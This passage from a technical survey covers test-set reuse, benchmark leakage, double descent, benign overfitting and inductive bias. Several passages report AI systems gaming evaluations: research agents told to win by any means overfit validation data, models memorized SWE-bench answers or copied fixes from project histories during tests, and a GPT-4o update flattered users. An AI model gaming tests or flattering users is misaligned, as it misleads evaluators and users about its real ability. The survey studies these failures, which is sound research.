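| ImageNet | ResNet with 152 layers | 78.3 | 67.0 |
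| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 |

Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Recht and colleagues considered three possible causes: chance in sampling the new set, adaptation to the old set, and a difference between the two distributions. Chance accounts for only about one point in either direction. Recent models lost the least, whereas adaptation should have made them lose the most, because they came after more years of tuning on the same images. On CIFAR-10, new accuracy was close to 1.69 times the old accuracy minus 72.7 points, so a model with a two-point lead on the old set led by about 3.4 points on the new one. On ImageNet the multiplier was 1.11. The ranking hardly changed on either dataset.

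Recht and colleagues found direct support for the remaining explanation, a difference in distribution. When they built an ImageNet test set from only the easiest images in their pool, the models' accuracies returned almost exactly to their original levels. The argument about slopes is less conclusive, because good models' scores bunch together near 100% and spread out again on a harder test set, which could hide a modest amount of adaptation.

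*A meta-analysis of overfitting in machine learning* (Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues, 2019) largely avoids this difficulty by using results from over 100 competitions on the site Kaggle. In a typical competition, entrants see their scores on one part of the test data throughout, but the final ranking depends on another part that the site uses only once. Both parts usually come from the same pool, so a drop in score between them points to adaptation rather than harder examples. The paper compares the two sets of scores and finds little evidence of substantial overfitting, even though entrants were competing for rank and could submit repeatedly.

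Fregonara and colleagues measured how much reported results improve when researchers break the rule and choose hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, on the test set. They trained 36,000 models, covering eight network designs on each of five image and language benchmarks. For each design and benchmark, they did 30 runs. In each run, they tried 30 random hyperparameter settings and chose the best one using either a separate validation set or the test set. Choosing on the test set raised reported accuracy by 0.08 to 0.18 points on CIFAR-10. The largest average gain was 2.8 points, on a language task with only 2,767 examples in total. For 35 of the 40 combinations of design and benchmark, the gain was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs.

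When every design was tuned on the test set, the best design stayed the same on all five benchmarks, though two pairs of nearly equal designs lower in the rankings swapped places. But when only one design at a time was tuned this way, 18 of the 40 overtook a rival. Tuning on the test set is therefore unfair to competitors who don't do it, even if it changes the rankings little when everyone does.

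This experiment provides less evidence about adaptive reuse than it may seem to, because random search fixes all 30 settings before the first score arrives. The growth rate that applies is therefore √(log k / n), which theory already predicts to be mild. Fregonara and colleagues acknowledge that search methods that learn from earlier scores might overfit more.

### Why the worst case did not happen

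One proposed explanation, from Mania, Miller and colleagues' *Model similarity mitigates test set overuse* (2019), is that models in ordinary research agree on most predictions. The paper proves better bounds for models that do. If two models give different answers on only 5% of examples, only those examples can affect the difference in their scores. With 10,000 test examples, the standard deviation of that difference is then at most 0.22 points. It is 0.7 points for two of the random rules in the attack, which disagree on half of all examples. Similarity protects the ranking of models more than their scores, which fits the pattern that Recht and colleagues found.

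Another explanation is that a successful method contains little information. A researcher may have seen hundreds of scores, but the resulting method is often a short list of familiar choices, such as a network design and a learning rate. If a colleague who never saw the scores could rebuild the model from that list, only the list can carry information about the test set. Arora and Zhang developed this idea in *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021), applying the arithmetic of the Occam bound to the list instead of the trained weights.

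Bertran and colleagues tested the idea on AI research agents, which are easier to study than people because an experimenter can start a fresh copy with no memory of the earlier work. An explorer agent used validation scores to improve models on eight tasks. Another agent compressed each successful strategy into a note of at most 32 tokens (word fragments). A third, the reproducer, received only this note and the training data. In 38 of 41 cases, the reproducer came within 5% of the explorer's result or beat it. In a language-modelling example, 16 tokens were enough, but performance fell sharply at eight. The explorers did as well with one-bit feedback as with full scores.

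The researchers then provoked overfitting by giving explorers the validation examples and telling them to maximize the score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on untouched data. A reproducer with a 128-token note failed to match the explorer at each of these 38 checkpoints, but at only 6 of the other 64. This is good evidence for the explanation, since the test could have contradicted it.

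The theorem contributes less than the experiment. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 5,000 validation examples, it allows a gap of about 20 points for a 32-token note. Bertran and colleagues accept that their bound is loose, because it treats every string of tokens as equally likely. The bound also applies only to the reproducer's model, not the explorer's.

Blum and Hardt offered a third explanation, that researchers who mainly respond to clear improvements over the previous best are in effect applying the Ladder by hand, so they ignore the small fluctuations that the majority-vote attack relies on. Allouah and Duchi show that this protection weakens when a benchmark reports several criteria, as many language-model benchmarks do. Suppose three models have error rates of (0.1, 0.9), (0.4, 0.4) and (0.9, 0.1) on two tasks. Each is the best under some weighting of the tasks, so each can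 set a record. With more criteria, there are many more ways to set a record, and every record reveals something about the test set. Allouah and Duchi prove that the number of test examples needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of criteria until, at a modest multiple of log k criteria, it reaches the √k scaling required to answer every adaptive question.

They also attacked data from four real benchmarks. Each submission was a router that sent each question to one of two language models, chosen at random. The final router followed a majority vote of the successful ones. In one condition, the attacker saw only overall scores that set a new record. In the other, the attacker saw the task-by-task results of any router, unless an earlier submission had matched or beaten it on every task. The table shows how often the final router came first on the reused questions but not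 on held-out ones.

| Benchmark | Overall records only | Task-by-task results |
|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 56.0% | 93.2% |
| LiveBench | 76.0% | 88.4% |
| HELM Lite | 0.8% | 99.2% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 61.2% | 100% |

Even the restricted feedback produced many false winners, partly because it included every new record, however small. The Ladder's step size sets a minimum improvement. When Allouah and Duchi required more than half a point on HELM Capabilities, the rate of false winners fell to 8.4% for overall records and 66.8% for task-by-task results. These were deliberate attacks with 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on the others, and Allouah and Duchi do not establish how often ordinary development comes close to this. However, the reassuring results from ImageNet and Kaggle come mostly from benchmarks with a single score and may not hold for leaderboards with ten.

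Automated research is a harder test of held-out evaluation than human research, because a program can consult a benchmark thousands of times. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) ran a loop in which a language model proposed up to eight changes to a data-classification program in each of 200 rounds. In the simplest version, the loop adopted the change that scored best on a fixed evaluation set if it beat the current program. The researchers then checked every adopted change on 50,000 separate examples. With an evaluation set of 2,000 examples, up to 20.7% of the adopted changes brought no real improvement, depending on the search method.

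The false steps hardly hurt the final programs. The programs' scores overstated the total improvement by at most 0.47 points on average, while the real gain was about 7 points for the strongest methods. The union bound would allow an overstatement of 5.3 points for 1,600 candidates fixed in advance and 2,000 examples. Many of the false steps must have had almost no effect, and some may have been real improvements too small to detect with the 50,000 examples.

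Sun and colleagues propose a stricter procedure, REUSE, which reports to the search only whether a change was adopted. It then divides the accepted risk of error among all possible histories of adoptions, much as the analysis of the Ladder does. In their runs it adopted no false changes and gained 7.02 points, against 7.04 for the simplest rule. It provided confidence in each step but did not produce a better final program. The experiment covers one dataset and a fairly small language model, so it leaves open whether stronger agents would find ways to exploit the scores.

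Of the three explanations, short descriptions have the most direct experimental support. Improvement-only feedback is the most fragile, since it depends on how much a benchmark publishes. All three concern the habits of the people and programs that use test sets, rather than the test sets themselves. An agent given direct access to the validation data and told to win broke those habits immediately.

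### A test unlike the intended use

Accuracy fell 11 to 14 points on the new ImageNet pictures, a larger effect than any these studies found from ordinary test-set reuse, as opposed to deliberate attacks. Recht and colleagues had tried to reproduce the original distribution, but small differences in how people selected the images still erased about five years of progress in accuracy. This is consistent with the test-set bound, which limits a model's error only on the distribution that supplied the test examples, because the new examples came from a slightly different one.

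Freiesleben and Zezulka treat this as a question about measurement, like the question of what an intelligence test measures. The statistical conditions support only a claim about expected error on one task and distribution. To conclude that a model is good at recognizing images in general, a researcher must also argue that the benchmark represents that ability and that the results hold on other reasonable versions of the benchmark. A government choosing between weather models needs a score that reflects the consequences of the decisions it will base on the forecasts, because the model with the lowest average error could still be a poor choice if it errs on the storms that matter most.

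More test examples do not help here. They narrow the margin of error around a quantity that may be the wrong one.

### Leaked questions

Language models are trained on internet text, which may include the questions and answers of public benchmarks. The Ladder and the reusable holdout don't help with this, because they limit what a developer can learn from scores, and a model trained on the answers has already been exposed to them before its first submission. No theorem about reuse can quantify the resulting error, because the amount of test information in the model is unknown and may be large. Bertran and colleagues note that their own argument has the same weakness, because restricting a note to 32 tokens doesn't limit information if the agent reading it has already memorized the validation data.

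The clearest case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems from public software projects. A model receives a description of a fault and must write a fix that passes tests it cannot see. OpenAI published the set in 2024 after experts reviewed the problems, and it became a standard measure of coding ability. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it would stop reporting scores on the set, and advised other developers to do the same.

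Part of the reason was that the tests were faulty. Engineers examined 138 problems that one of OpenAI's models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details that the description never mentioned, such as a particular function name. Others checked for features that belonged to a different request. These flaws are a mismatch between the test and its purpose, and they would exist even if no model had ever seen a question. The audited problems were ones models tended to fail, so the rate for the whole set is lower, but the flawed problems found in the audit alone make up about 16% of the 500.

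The other reason was leakage. OpenAI had one model question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to find out what they had memorized. For some problems, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description. Google's model did so when given only a problem's ID number. One of OpenAI's models also solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, the model mentioned a parameter that the hidden tests required but the description omitted, and identified roughly which later release of the software had introduced it.

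Faulty tests increase the benefit of leakage. If a test rejects correct solutions that differ from the original, a model that has memorized the original has an advantage over one that can only program well. OpenAI's evidence shows that leakage occurred and that it helped, but not how much it raised scores. It is therefore unclear how much of the best score's rise from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months came from better programming.

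OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a successor but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken too. By then, the best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. This leakage happens during the test, so even a model with clean training data could benefit from it.

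### Private tests

The obvious response is to keep the questions or answers secret. OpenAI now favours tasks that experts write privately, though it concedes that they are expensive. But to test a company's model, an outside evaluator normally has to send the questions to the company's computers, because the company will not hand over the model. Until recently, evaluators relied on contracts and on promises not to store the questions.

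In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a technical alternative. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, describe a sealed computing environment where the company puts its model and the evaluator puts its questions. Cryptographic checks let each side verify that the other cannot see what it put in. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* identifies the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which is small and not one of Google's strongest. Two outside evaluators, first AVERI and then Singapore's AI Safety Institute, tested it with unreleased questions.

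The method closes one route for leakage, from the test session to the developer. It does not help if the questions resemble material that is already public. It also does not stop a developer who reuses the test from adapting to the score shown after each session. To prevent that, an evaluator would need to combine the sealed environment with something like the Ladder.

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 language-model benchmarks to see whether secrecy keeps them useful for longer. They considered a benchmark saturated when its scores could no longer reliably separate the five best models, and found that 29 of the 60 were highly saturated. Private benchmarks were no less saturated than public ones, and the researchers conclude that test creators should not rely on secrecy alone. A benchmark's age and its number of test questions were the most consistent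 predictors of saturation.

The comparison is weak evidence because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. The saturation index also depends heavily on how the margin of error is calculated. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues calculate the margin as if a test with n questions had only √n. If the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best 89% on a benchmark with 10,000 questions, the index is 0.95 out of 1, or very highly saturated. With the usual margin of error, it would be 0.005, because 10,000 questions are enough to detect a one-point difference. The researchers report that the ordering of benchmarks changes little between the two calculations, but fewer than one in five benchmarks stay in the same category.

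Saturation is a different problem from leakage. Scores bunch together near the top when models have memorized the answers, but also when they have learned the task. Secrecy can prevent only memorization, and a private benchmark may have prevented it even if it saturates as fast as a public one.

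## Overfitting

Researchers use held-out data to catch overfitting, which loosely means fitting the sample in ways that do not carry over to new data. Tuning models to a reused test set is one form of it. The word has several other meanings, and a model can overfit in one sense but not in the others.

### Four meanings

In machine learning, "overfitting" can refer to any of these:

- **A large gap.** Test error is much higher than training error.
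- **Rising test error.** New data get worse predictions as training continues or as the model grows.
- **Needless complexity.** A simpler model would predict new data at least as well.
- **Fitted noise.** The model reproduces the training labels exactly, including the wrong ones. This is also known as interpolation.

*What is overfitting?*, a short philosophical abstract, identifies comparing errors as the meaning researchers most readily agree on. Some compare training error with test error, and others compare it with the Bayes error, the lowest error that any model could achieve. Either way, the modeller has to decide how large a difference is acceptable. A second basic meaning concerns a model's simplicity, and according to the abstract, researchers often leave it unclear which of the two they mean.

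A variant of the cat example shows how the meanings of overfitting differ. Suppose that 10% of the labels are wrong at random, in both the training and test data, and that the learner starts with a rule that recognizes every cat. The rule's error is 10% on both sets. The learner then adds an exception for every training photograph whose label disagrees with the rule, about 5,000 of them. Training error falls to zero, but test error stays at 10% because no new photograph is identical to an old one. The final model has a 10-point gap between training and test error, has memorized all the noise, and contains 5,000 useless exceptions. Yet its test error never rose, and no model could do better on new photographs.

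The gap in this example is unavoidable for any model that fits the noise. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that a model with zero training error on noisy data has a gap at least as large as the noise level, however much data it was trained on. So one can't tell from the gap alone whether memorizing is harmful. Harm can also occur without memorizing. In a regression example below, the part of test error above the unavoidable noise rises ninefold while the model still has too few parameters to fit the noise exactly.

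### The bias–variance decomposition

Textbooks usually explain overfitting with the bias–variance decomposition, which applies to squared loss. At a fixed input x, let the label be y = f(x) + ε, where f(x) is the true value and ε is noise with mean zero and variance σ². Imagine training the same learner on many different samples. Its prediction h(x) varies from sample to sample around an average m(x). Then

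E[(y − h(x))²] = (f(x) − m(x))² + E[(h(x) − m(x))²] + σ²

The three terms are the squared bias, the variance and the noise. The formula comes from writing y − h as (y − f) + (f − m) + (m − h), squaring it and taking the average. The cross terms average to zero because the noise in a new label has mean zero and is independent of the training sample, and h averages to m.

This decomposition is an identity, so it holds for every learner. Suppose the true value is 10. A learner that predicts 8 on half of all samples and 12 on the other half has no bias and a variance of 4. One that always predicts 7 has a squared bias of 9 and no variance. A third that always predicts 10 has neither bias nor variance. The identity does not require one term to grow when the other shrinks. Recht (2025), in *Overfitting to theories of overfitting*, makes this objection to calling the decomposition a trade-off.

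Wilson also considers "trade-off" a misnomer and gives ensembles as a counterexample. Averaging the predictions of k models with the same bias and unrelated errors divides the variance by k and leaves the bias unchanged. In practice the models' errors are correlated, so the variance falls by less, but the bias still doesn't increase.

### The U-shaped curve

The textbook account adds that more complex models have lower bias and higher variance, so as complexity grows, test error falls and then rises, forming a U. The best model is at the bottom of the U, between underfitting and overfitting. This is often true, but it is an empirical claim about a particular family of models, a way of training them and a kind of data, and it does not follow from the bias-variance identity.

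The bounds do not imply that a larger hypothesis class leads to a larger error. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (Lafon and Thomas, 2021) splits a model's excess error into two parts. The approximation error is the gap between the best model in the class and the best possible model, and the estimation error is the gap between the chosen model and the best in the class. Enlarging the class can reduce the approximation error but never increase it. The theory gives an upper bound on the estimation error that rises with the VC dimension, but the error itself need not rise.

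Wilson illustrates this by fitting three kinds of polynomial: order 2, order 15, and order 15 with a penalty that grows with the power of x. The data came from three functions of varying complexity, with training sets of different sizes. Averaged over 100 fits, the penalized polynomial did at least as well as the others in every case. It used the high powers only when the data required them, so nobody had to choose the order at the bottom of a U-shaped test-error curve.

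### Double descent

*The Elements of Statistical Learning*, the standard textbook by Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman, warned that a model with zero training error "will typically generalize poorly". In 2019, Belkin and colleagues measured the test error of neural networks, decision trees and ensembles as they increased the models' capacity. Test error fell and then rose in the classical U shape up to the interpolation threshold, where a model is just large enough to fit the training data exactly. Past the threshold, test error fell again, sometimes below its earlier minimum, a pattern known as double descent.

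One experiment used 4,000 handwritten digits in ten categories and networks with a single hidden layer. Test error peaked near 40,000 parameters, one for each combination of example and category. A network with only about 50 hidden units has that many parameters, so most current networks for such small datasets are far beyond the peak.

*Deep Double Descent* (2019) reports the same pattern in larger networks, for image classification with noisy labels and for machine translation. In one set of experiments, which Lafon and Thomas describe, the researchers gave 15% of the CIFAR-10 training images wrong labels and trained ResNet18 networks for up to 4,000 passes over the data. Test error fell, rose and fell again as the networks became wider, and did the same within a single long training run.

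"Deep Double Descent" defines the effective model complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of examples it can fit with almost no training error. Training longer or widening the network raises this number. The paper hypothesizes that raising it reduces test error when it is well below or well above the size of the training set. When the two are close, raising it may reduce or increase test error, and the hypothesis does not predict which. The hypothesis is informal and does not specify how close the two must be for this to happen.

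More training data can therefore make a model worse. Extra examples move the threshold towards larger models, so a model that was past the peak may end up on it. In the translation experiments, some models did worse with 18,000 training sentences than with 4,000.

Double descent also occurs outside deep networks, and Wilson traces it to work by Opper and colleagues in 1989. In 2023, Curth and colleagues argued that for several simpler methods the second descent depends on how parameters are counted. When they replaced the raw count with an effective number of parameters, the curve was U-shaped again. Sterkenburg and colleagues note that this analysis did not cover deep learning.

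### A regression that shows the peak

Linear regression shows double descent, and *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) calculates it exactly. In the paper's simplest case, each of n examples has p independent features with variance 1, and the label is a weighted sum of the features plus noise. When p is smaller than n, ordinary least squares picks the weights. When p is larger, many choices of weights fit the labels exactly, and the method takes the one whose squared weights have the smallest sum. Gradient descent starting from zero reaches the same solution.

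Let the noise variance be 1 and the sum of the squared true weights, the signal strength, be 4. For large n and p, the excess error, meaning squared error above the unavoidable noise, approaches

(p/n) / (1 − p/n) when p < n

4(1 − n/p) + 1 / (p/n − 1) when p > n

The table also includes ridge regression, which adds a penalty on the squared weights. Here the penalty has its best possible strength.

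| p/n | Squared bias | Variance | Excess error | Excess error with best ridge penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 1.40 |
| 1.1 | 0.36 | 10 | 10.36 | 1.71 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2.56 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 0.11 | 3.71 | 3.69 |

Near p = n, there is practically only one way to fit the labels, and it requires large weights that cancel each other on the training examples but not on new ones. With more features, the method can fit the same labels with smaller weights. The sum of squared weights is about 13.6 at p/n = 1.1 but only 3 at p/n = 2. This is why the variance decreases past the peak, even though the model has more parameters and still fits all the noise.

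The same formula shows that more data can increase the error. With 200 features, the excess error is 3 with 100 examples, rises to 9.4 with 180, and falls to 1 with 400.

The ridge column has no peak. Hastie and colleagues prove that the best penalty beats the exact fit at every ratio in this setting, and that cross-validation, which holds out different training examples in turn, finds that penalty when n and p are large. So the peak comes from leaving the fit unregularized, and a practitioner who tunes the penalty on held-out data would not see it.

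This simple case does not show why very large models do well. Past the peak, the excess error never falls below 3, which is three times the error at p/n = 0.5 and not much better than the 4 from ignoring the features and predicting zero. Each added feature also has its own true weight, so increasing p changes the problem as well as the model, whereas widening a neural network changes only the model. Networks also learn their features during training, while the features in this regression are fixed in advance.

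Hastie and colleagues get closer to the behaviour of networks by changing the data. They treat the features as many noisy measurements of a few hidden quantities on which the label depends, so each new feature adds information about those quantities. In their examples with such data, error falls steadily past the threshold and is lowest for the largest models, where the best ridge penalty shrinks to zero.

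### Where the fitted noise goes

In the regression above, fitting the noise always made predictions worse. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when it does almost no harm. They studied the same smallest-weights solution but let the inputs vary more in some directions than in others, where a direction is a weighted combination of features. They found that the data need a few high-variance directions, which carry the signal, and very many low-variance directions, which absorb the noise.

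Suppose there are 1,000 training examples whose inputs have variance 1 in ten directions and variance 0.00001 in a million others. To fit a wrong label, the solution makes a tiny adjustment in each of the million weak directions, following that example's pattern, and these adjustments add up to the full correction on that example. A new example has an unrelated pattern, so the adjustments nearly cancel, leaving only about a thousandth of the correction, with a random sign. Together, all 1,000 corrections add an error of about 0.001 times the noise variance. Nagarajan and Kolter's linear classifier, which stored its training noise in a long block of coordinates and still classified new examples correctly, worked the same way.

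The general condition uses two measures of how many directions there effectively are. Order the variances from largest to smallest as λ₁, λ₂ and so on, and leave out the first k. Then define

r_k = (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …) / λ_{k+1}

R_k = (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …)² / (λ²_{k+1} + λ²_{k+2} + …)

If the remaining variances are all equal, both formulas simply count them. Let k* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least a certain constant times n. Bartlett and colleagues prove that, up to constant factors, the noise adds

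σ² · (k*/n + n/R_{k*})

to the error. The k*/n term is the ordinary cost of estimating the strong directions, and the other is the cost of hiding noise in the weak ones. In the example, they are 0.01 and 0.001. With 2,000 weak directions instead of a million, the cost of hiding the noise would be about half the noise variance. To learn the signal as well, the total variance must be small compared with n times the largest variance. Here it is 20 against 1,000.

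These demands are hard to meet together, because the weak directions must be numerous and similar in variance, yet their total variance must be small. If the data have infinitely many directions with fixed variances, only a very narrow range of variance patterns qualifies. For example, overfitting is never benign when the variances fall like 1/k^α with α above 1. Many more patterns qualify when the number of directions is finite but grows faster than the number of examples, and a small amount of equal noise in every direction can then be enough.

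The theorem is about linear regression. Very wide networks behave almost like linear models under some conditions, but Bartlett and colleagues concede that the theorem's assumptions about the inputs fail even then. They present the extension to deep networks as an open problem.

### Tempered and catastrophic overfitting

Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, argue that most networks in actual use do not overfit benignly. They classify a learning method by what happens to its test error as the training set grows without limit:

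- **Benign:** the error approaches the lowest possible value.
- **Tempered:** it settles at a higher but still useful level.
- **Catastrophic:** it grows without limit in regression, or reaches the level of random guessing in classification.

The cat classifier with 5,000 exceptions is an example of benign overfitting. A classifier that gives each new photograph the label of the most similar training photograph also has zero training error, but its overfitting is tempered. With 10% of labels wrong, its error approaches 18% instead of 10%, because either the copied label or the new photograph's label may be wrong. Overfitting is catastrophic in regression with exactly as many parameters as examples.

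For kernel regression, which predicts by comparing a new input with the training inputs, Mallinar and colleagues derived the boundaries between benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting. These depend on the kernel's eigenvalues, which take the place of the variances above. If the eigenvalues fall like 1/i^α, with α above 1, an exact fit has a test error of α times the noise variance, which is tempered. Decay faster than every such power is catastrophic, and decay slightly slower than every such power is benign. The common Laplace kernel has α = (d + 1)/d for inputs with d dimensions, so fitting the noise doubles the error in one dimension but adds only 10% in ten. The Gaussian kernel is catastrophic. Adding any fixed ridge penalty makes all of these kernels benign. The derivation relies on approximations from statistical physics, but their simulations matched it closely.

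They found tempered overfitting in neural networks. They trained large ResNets to tell animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10 after flipping some of the training labels. Networks that fitted every label kept making errors on correctly labelled test images, and as the training set grew, the error rate approached roughly the share of flipped labels.

These results are compatible with those of Bartlett and colleagues, whose benign cases mostly involve the number of dimensions growing faster than the number of examples. Mallinar and colleagues hold the dimension fixed as the data grow, which is closer to how people build image datasets. However, they used datasets of moderate size and leave open whether overfitting is benign or catastrophic on some realistic tasks.

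### Early stopping

The same networks did much better when training stopped early. On a task with two kinds of house-number digits, test error approached zero as the data grew, even when a sizeable share of the labels were wrong. In a smaller experiment, Mallinar and colleagues trained a network to predict a constant, 1, from labels with a noise variance of 1. Test error soon came close to its minimum. It began to rise at about the time training error fell below 1, the lowest test error any model could have, because from then on the network could reduce training error only by fitting noise.

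Practitioners rarely know the noise level, so they watch the error on a held-out set and stop training when it starts to rise. Schmidt (2023) observes in *Testing for Overfitting* that this often produces a model that generalizes well, but that the justification is usually heuristic. Theory offers some support, since Hastie and colleagues point to a close mathematical connection between stopping gradient descent early and adding a ridge penalty. But when double descent occurs within a single run, stopping at the first rise may miss a later, deeper fall in error.

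### Repeated passes over scarce text

Overfitting was a minor concern for the largest language models while developers had enough text to use most of it only once. It matters again now that computing power is growing faster than the supply of text. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff and colleagues found that training on the same text up to four times was almost as good as training on new text, but that the benefit of further repetition gradually disappeared.

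Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied in *Pre-training under infinite compute* what to do when text is limited but computing power is not. With 200 million tokens of text, very little by current standards, adding parameters and passes over the data eventually made the held-out loss worse. Stronger weight decay, a form of regularization, fixed this. The best value was about 30 times the usual one, and with it the loss fell steadily as the models grew. Averaging several independently trained models lowered the loss further. The combined method matched their baseline with about a fifth of the data.

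This result agrees with the ridge column in the regression table. In both cases, the harm that seemed to come from size came from a penalty too weak for that size. Held-out loss rose while training loss fell, which is the usual sign of overfitting and led directly to the remedy, a stronger penalty.

### Optimizing a learned reward

Developers also use "over-optimization" for a related failure in training from human preferences. They collect comparisons in which people choose the better of two answers, train a reward model to predict those choices, and then train a language model to score highly on the reward model. If the language model is trained this way for long enough, its score keeps rising while its answers get worse.

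Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human judgement is expensive, so a large reward model took its place as the true objective. They used its verdicts to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and optimized language models against those. Let d be the square root of the relative entropy between the optimized model and the original. When the method was to generate many answers and keep the highest-scoring one, the true reward followed

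true reward = d(α − βd)

for constants α and β that depended on the reward model. It peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back to its starting value at twice that distance. Larger reward models reached higher peaks.

Random error in the scores does not by itself explain the decline. Suppose each score is the answer's true quality plus an independent error, and both have the same normal distribution. Choosing answers with higher scores then always improves true quality on average, but only half as fast as the scores rise. For quality to fall, the errors must get worse among the answers that optimization reaches, for example because the reward model overrates a style that was rare in its training data.

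This is overfitting in the sense of rising test error, since the measured objective improves while the intended one declines. But there may be no gap between the language model's scores on training prompts and on held-out prompts, because the scoring itself is faulty. Held-out prompts therefore reveal the problem only if people, or a better judge, assess the answers.

In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had begun to flatter users excessively. The company later said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings was among the changes that had weakened its main safeguard against flattery. The update had done well in standard offline evaluations and in trials with a small group of users.

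### Is one word enough?

The term "benign overfitting" sounds like a contradiction, as Curth noted in 2025, because "overfitting" already implies poor generalization. Sterkenburg and colleagues follow Curth in writing "benign interpolation" instead. *What is overfitting?* lists adaptive, benign, tempered, catastrophic and sequential overfitting as recent varieties, and asks what basic concept they are varieties of.

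Mallinar and colleagues reserve "overfitting" for methods that fit the training data exactly and use "fitting" for the rest. Under this convention, a network whose training stops early fits benignly, and one trained to an exact fit overfits in a tempered way. The convention is consistent, but it does not count the regression at p/n = 0.9 as overfitting, though its excess error is 9 and most statisticians would call it a clear case.

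Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* that understanding overfitting may be necessary for working out what happens inside networks. Their toy networks stored individual training examples when data were scarce and general features when data were plentiful, and test error peaked in between. If larger models do the same, overfitting is also a difference in what a network represents, and researchers could look for that difference directly.

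An exact fit is better called "interpolation", which describes what the model did without implying harm. "Overfitting" is most useful when the training objective improves while a held-out measurement gets worse. That diagnosis still helps practitioners, who can respond by stopping training earlier, penalizing more, or finding a better measure of the objective. Using the terms this way requires a held-out measurement that training has not influenced, but it doesn't require a bound or a U-shaped curve.

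## Inductive bias

A model large enough to interpolate its training data can do so in many ways, most of which predict new data badly. Since they all fit the training data, something other than that data must determine which one the learner ends up with, and this is called inductive bias.

### Why a learner needs a bias

Tom Mitchell made the basic argument in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (1980). Suppose three yes-or-no features describe each animal, which gives 8 possible animals and 2⁸ = 256 possible rules for which of them are cats. A learner without bias starts with all 256 rules as candidates. After it sees the labels of five animals, 8 rules still fit, one for each way of labelling the other three. For each unseen animal, four of these rules label it a cat and four do not. The same tie arises with any number of features and any training set, so the learner has no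 basis for labelling animals it has not seen. Mitchell used "bias" for any basis for choosing between rules other than their fit to the data, and concluded that learning requires one. The no-free-lunch theorems later turned this argument into a proof.

A more exact definition treats bias as a missing premise. In the version that Riddle (1999) gives in lecture notes on machine learning, the inductive bias of a learner L is any minimal set of assertions B such that, for every true rule, every training set D and every new input x,

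B, D and x together logically imply L(x, D)

where L(x, D) is the label that the learner gives to x after training on D. In other words, the bias consists of the assumptions that would make the learner's guesses follow from the data. Take the rules of the form "cat if the picture's average brightness exceeds a", and suppose a picture with brightness 0.3 is not a cat and one with 0.6 is. If the true rule has this form, a picture with brightness 0.8 must be a cat. For a picture with brightness 0.5, nothing follows. A learner that answers anyway, perhaps by putting the boundary halfway between the two examples, is relying on a further assumption.

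### From excluding models to ranking them

The brightness learner has a restriction bias, because it excludes every rule of another form. A preference bias ranks the models that fit the data without excluding any. Riddle illustrates preference bias with ID3, a method for growing decision trees. Trees can express any rule, but ID3 searches from simple trees to complex ones, so it tends to settle on a simple one. Riddle's notes call preference biases more desirable. One reason is that a restriction bias can exclude the true rule, and the learner then can't find it however much data it has.

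In bounds based on the VC dimension, inductive bias helps by restricting the model class, since a smaller class has a smaller bound. Deep learning made that view of bias hard to maintain. Networks that can fit random labels rule out almost no labeling of the training set, so their success must come from how training selects among the models that fit.

Wilson calls such a ranking a "soft inductive bias" and considers it generally better than a restriction. The penalized polynomial in the previous section had one, because its penalty has the form Σ γʲwⱼ², where wⱼ is the coefficient of xʲ and γ is greater than 1. With γ = 10, a coefficient of 1 adds 100 to the penalty if it is on x² but 10 billion if it is on x¹⁰. Wilson also says that a standard textbook favored a polynomial of intermediate order only because it penalized all coefficients equally. With a penalty that rises with the order,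 a very high order could have come out best.

### Architecture

Convolution is the standard example of a bias that comes from a network's design. The smallest network in Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko's *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) starts with a layer that turns a 28 by 28 picture into six maps of the same size, or 4,704 output values. The number of weights depends on what the designer assumes about pictures:

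| Design of the layer | Weights |
|---|---|
| Every output depends on all 784 pixels | 3,687,936 |
| Every output depends only on a 3 by 3 patch | 42,336 |
| In addition, all positions in a map share the same nine weights | 54 |

A convolutional layer is built on the assumptions that nearby pixels are related and that a useful pattern, such as an edge, is equally useful anywhere in the picture. Weight sharing makes the layer translation-equivariant, meaning that shifting the picture shifts the feature maps by the same amount. A fully connected layer, the first row of the table, could compute the same maps, but it would have to learn the edge detector separately at each position.

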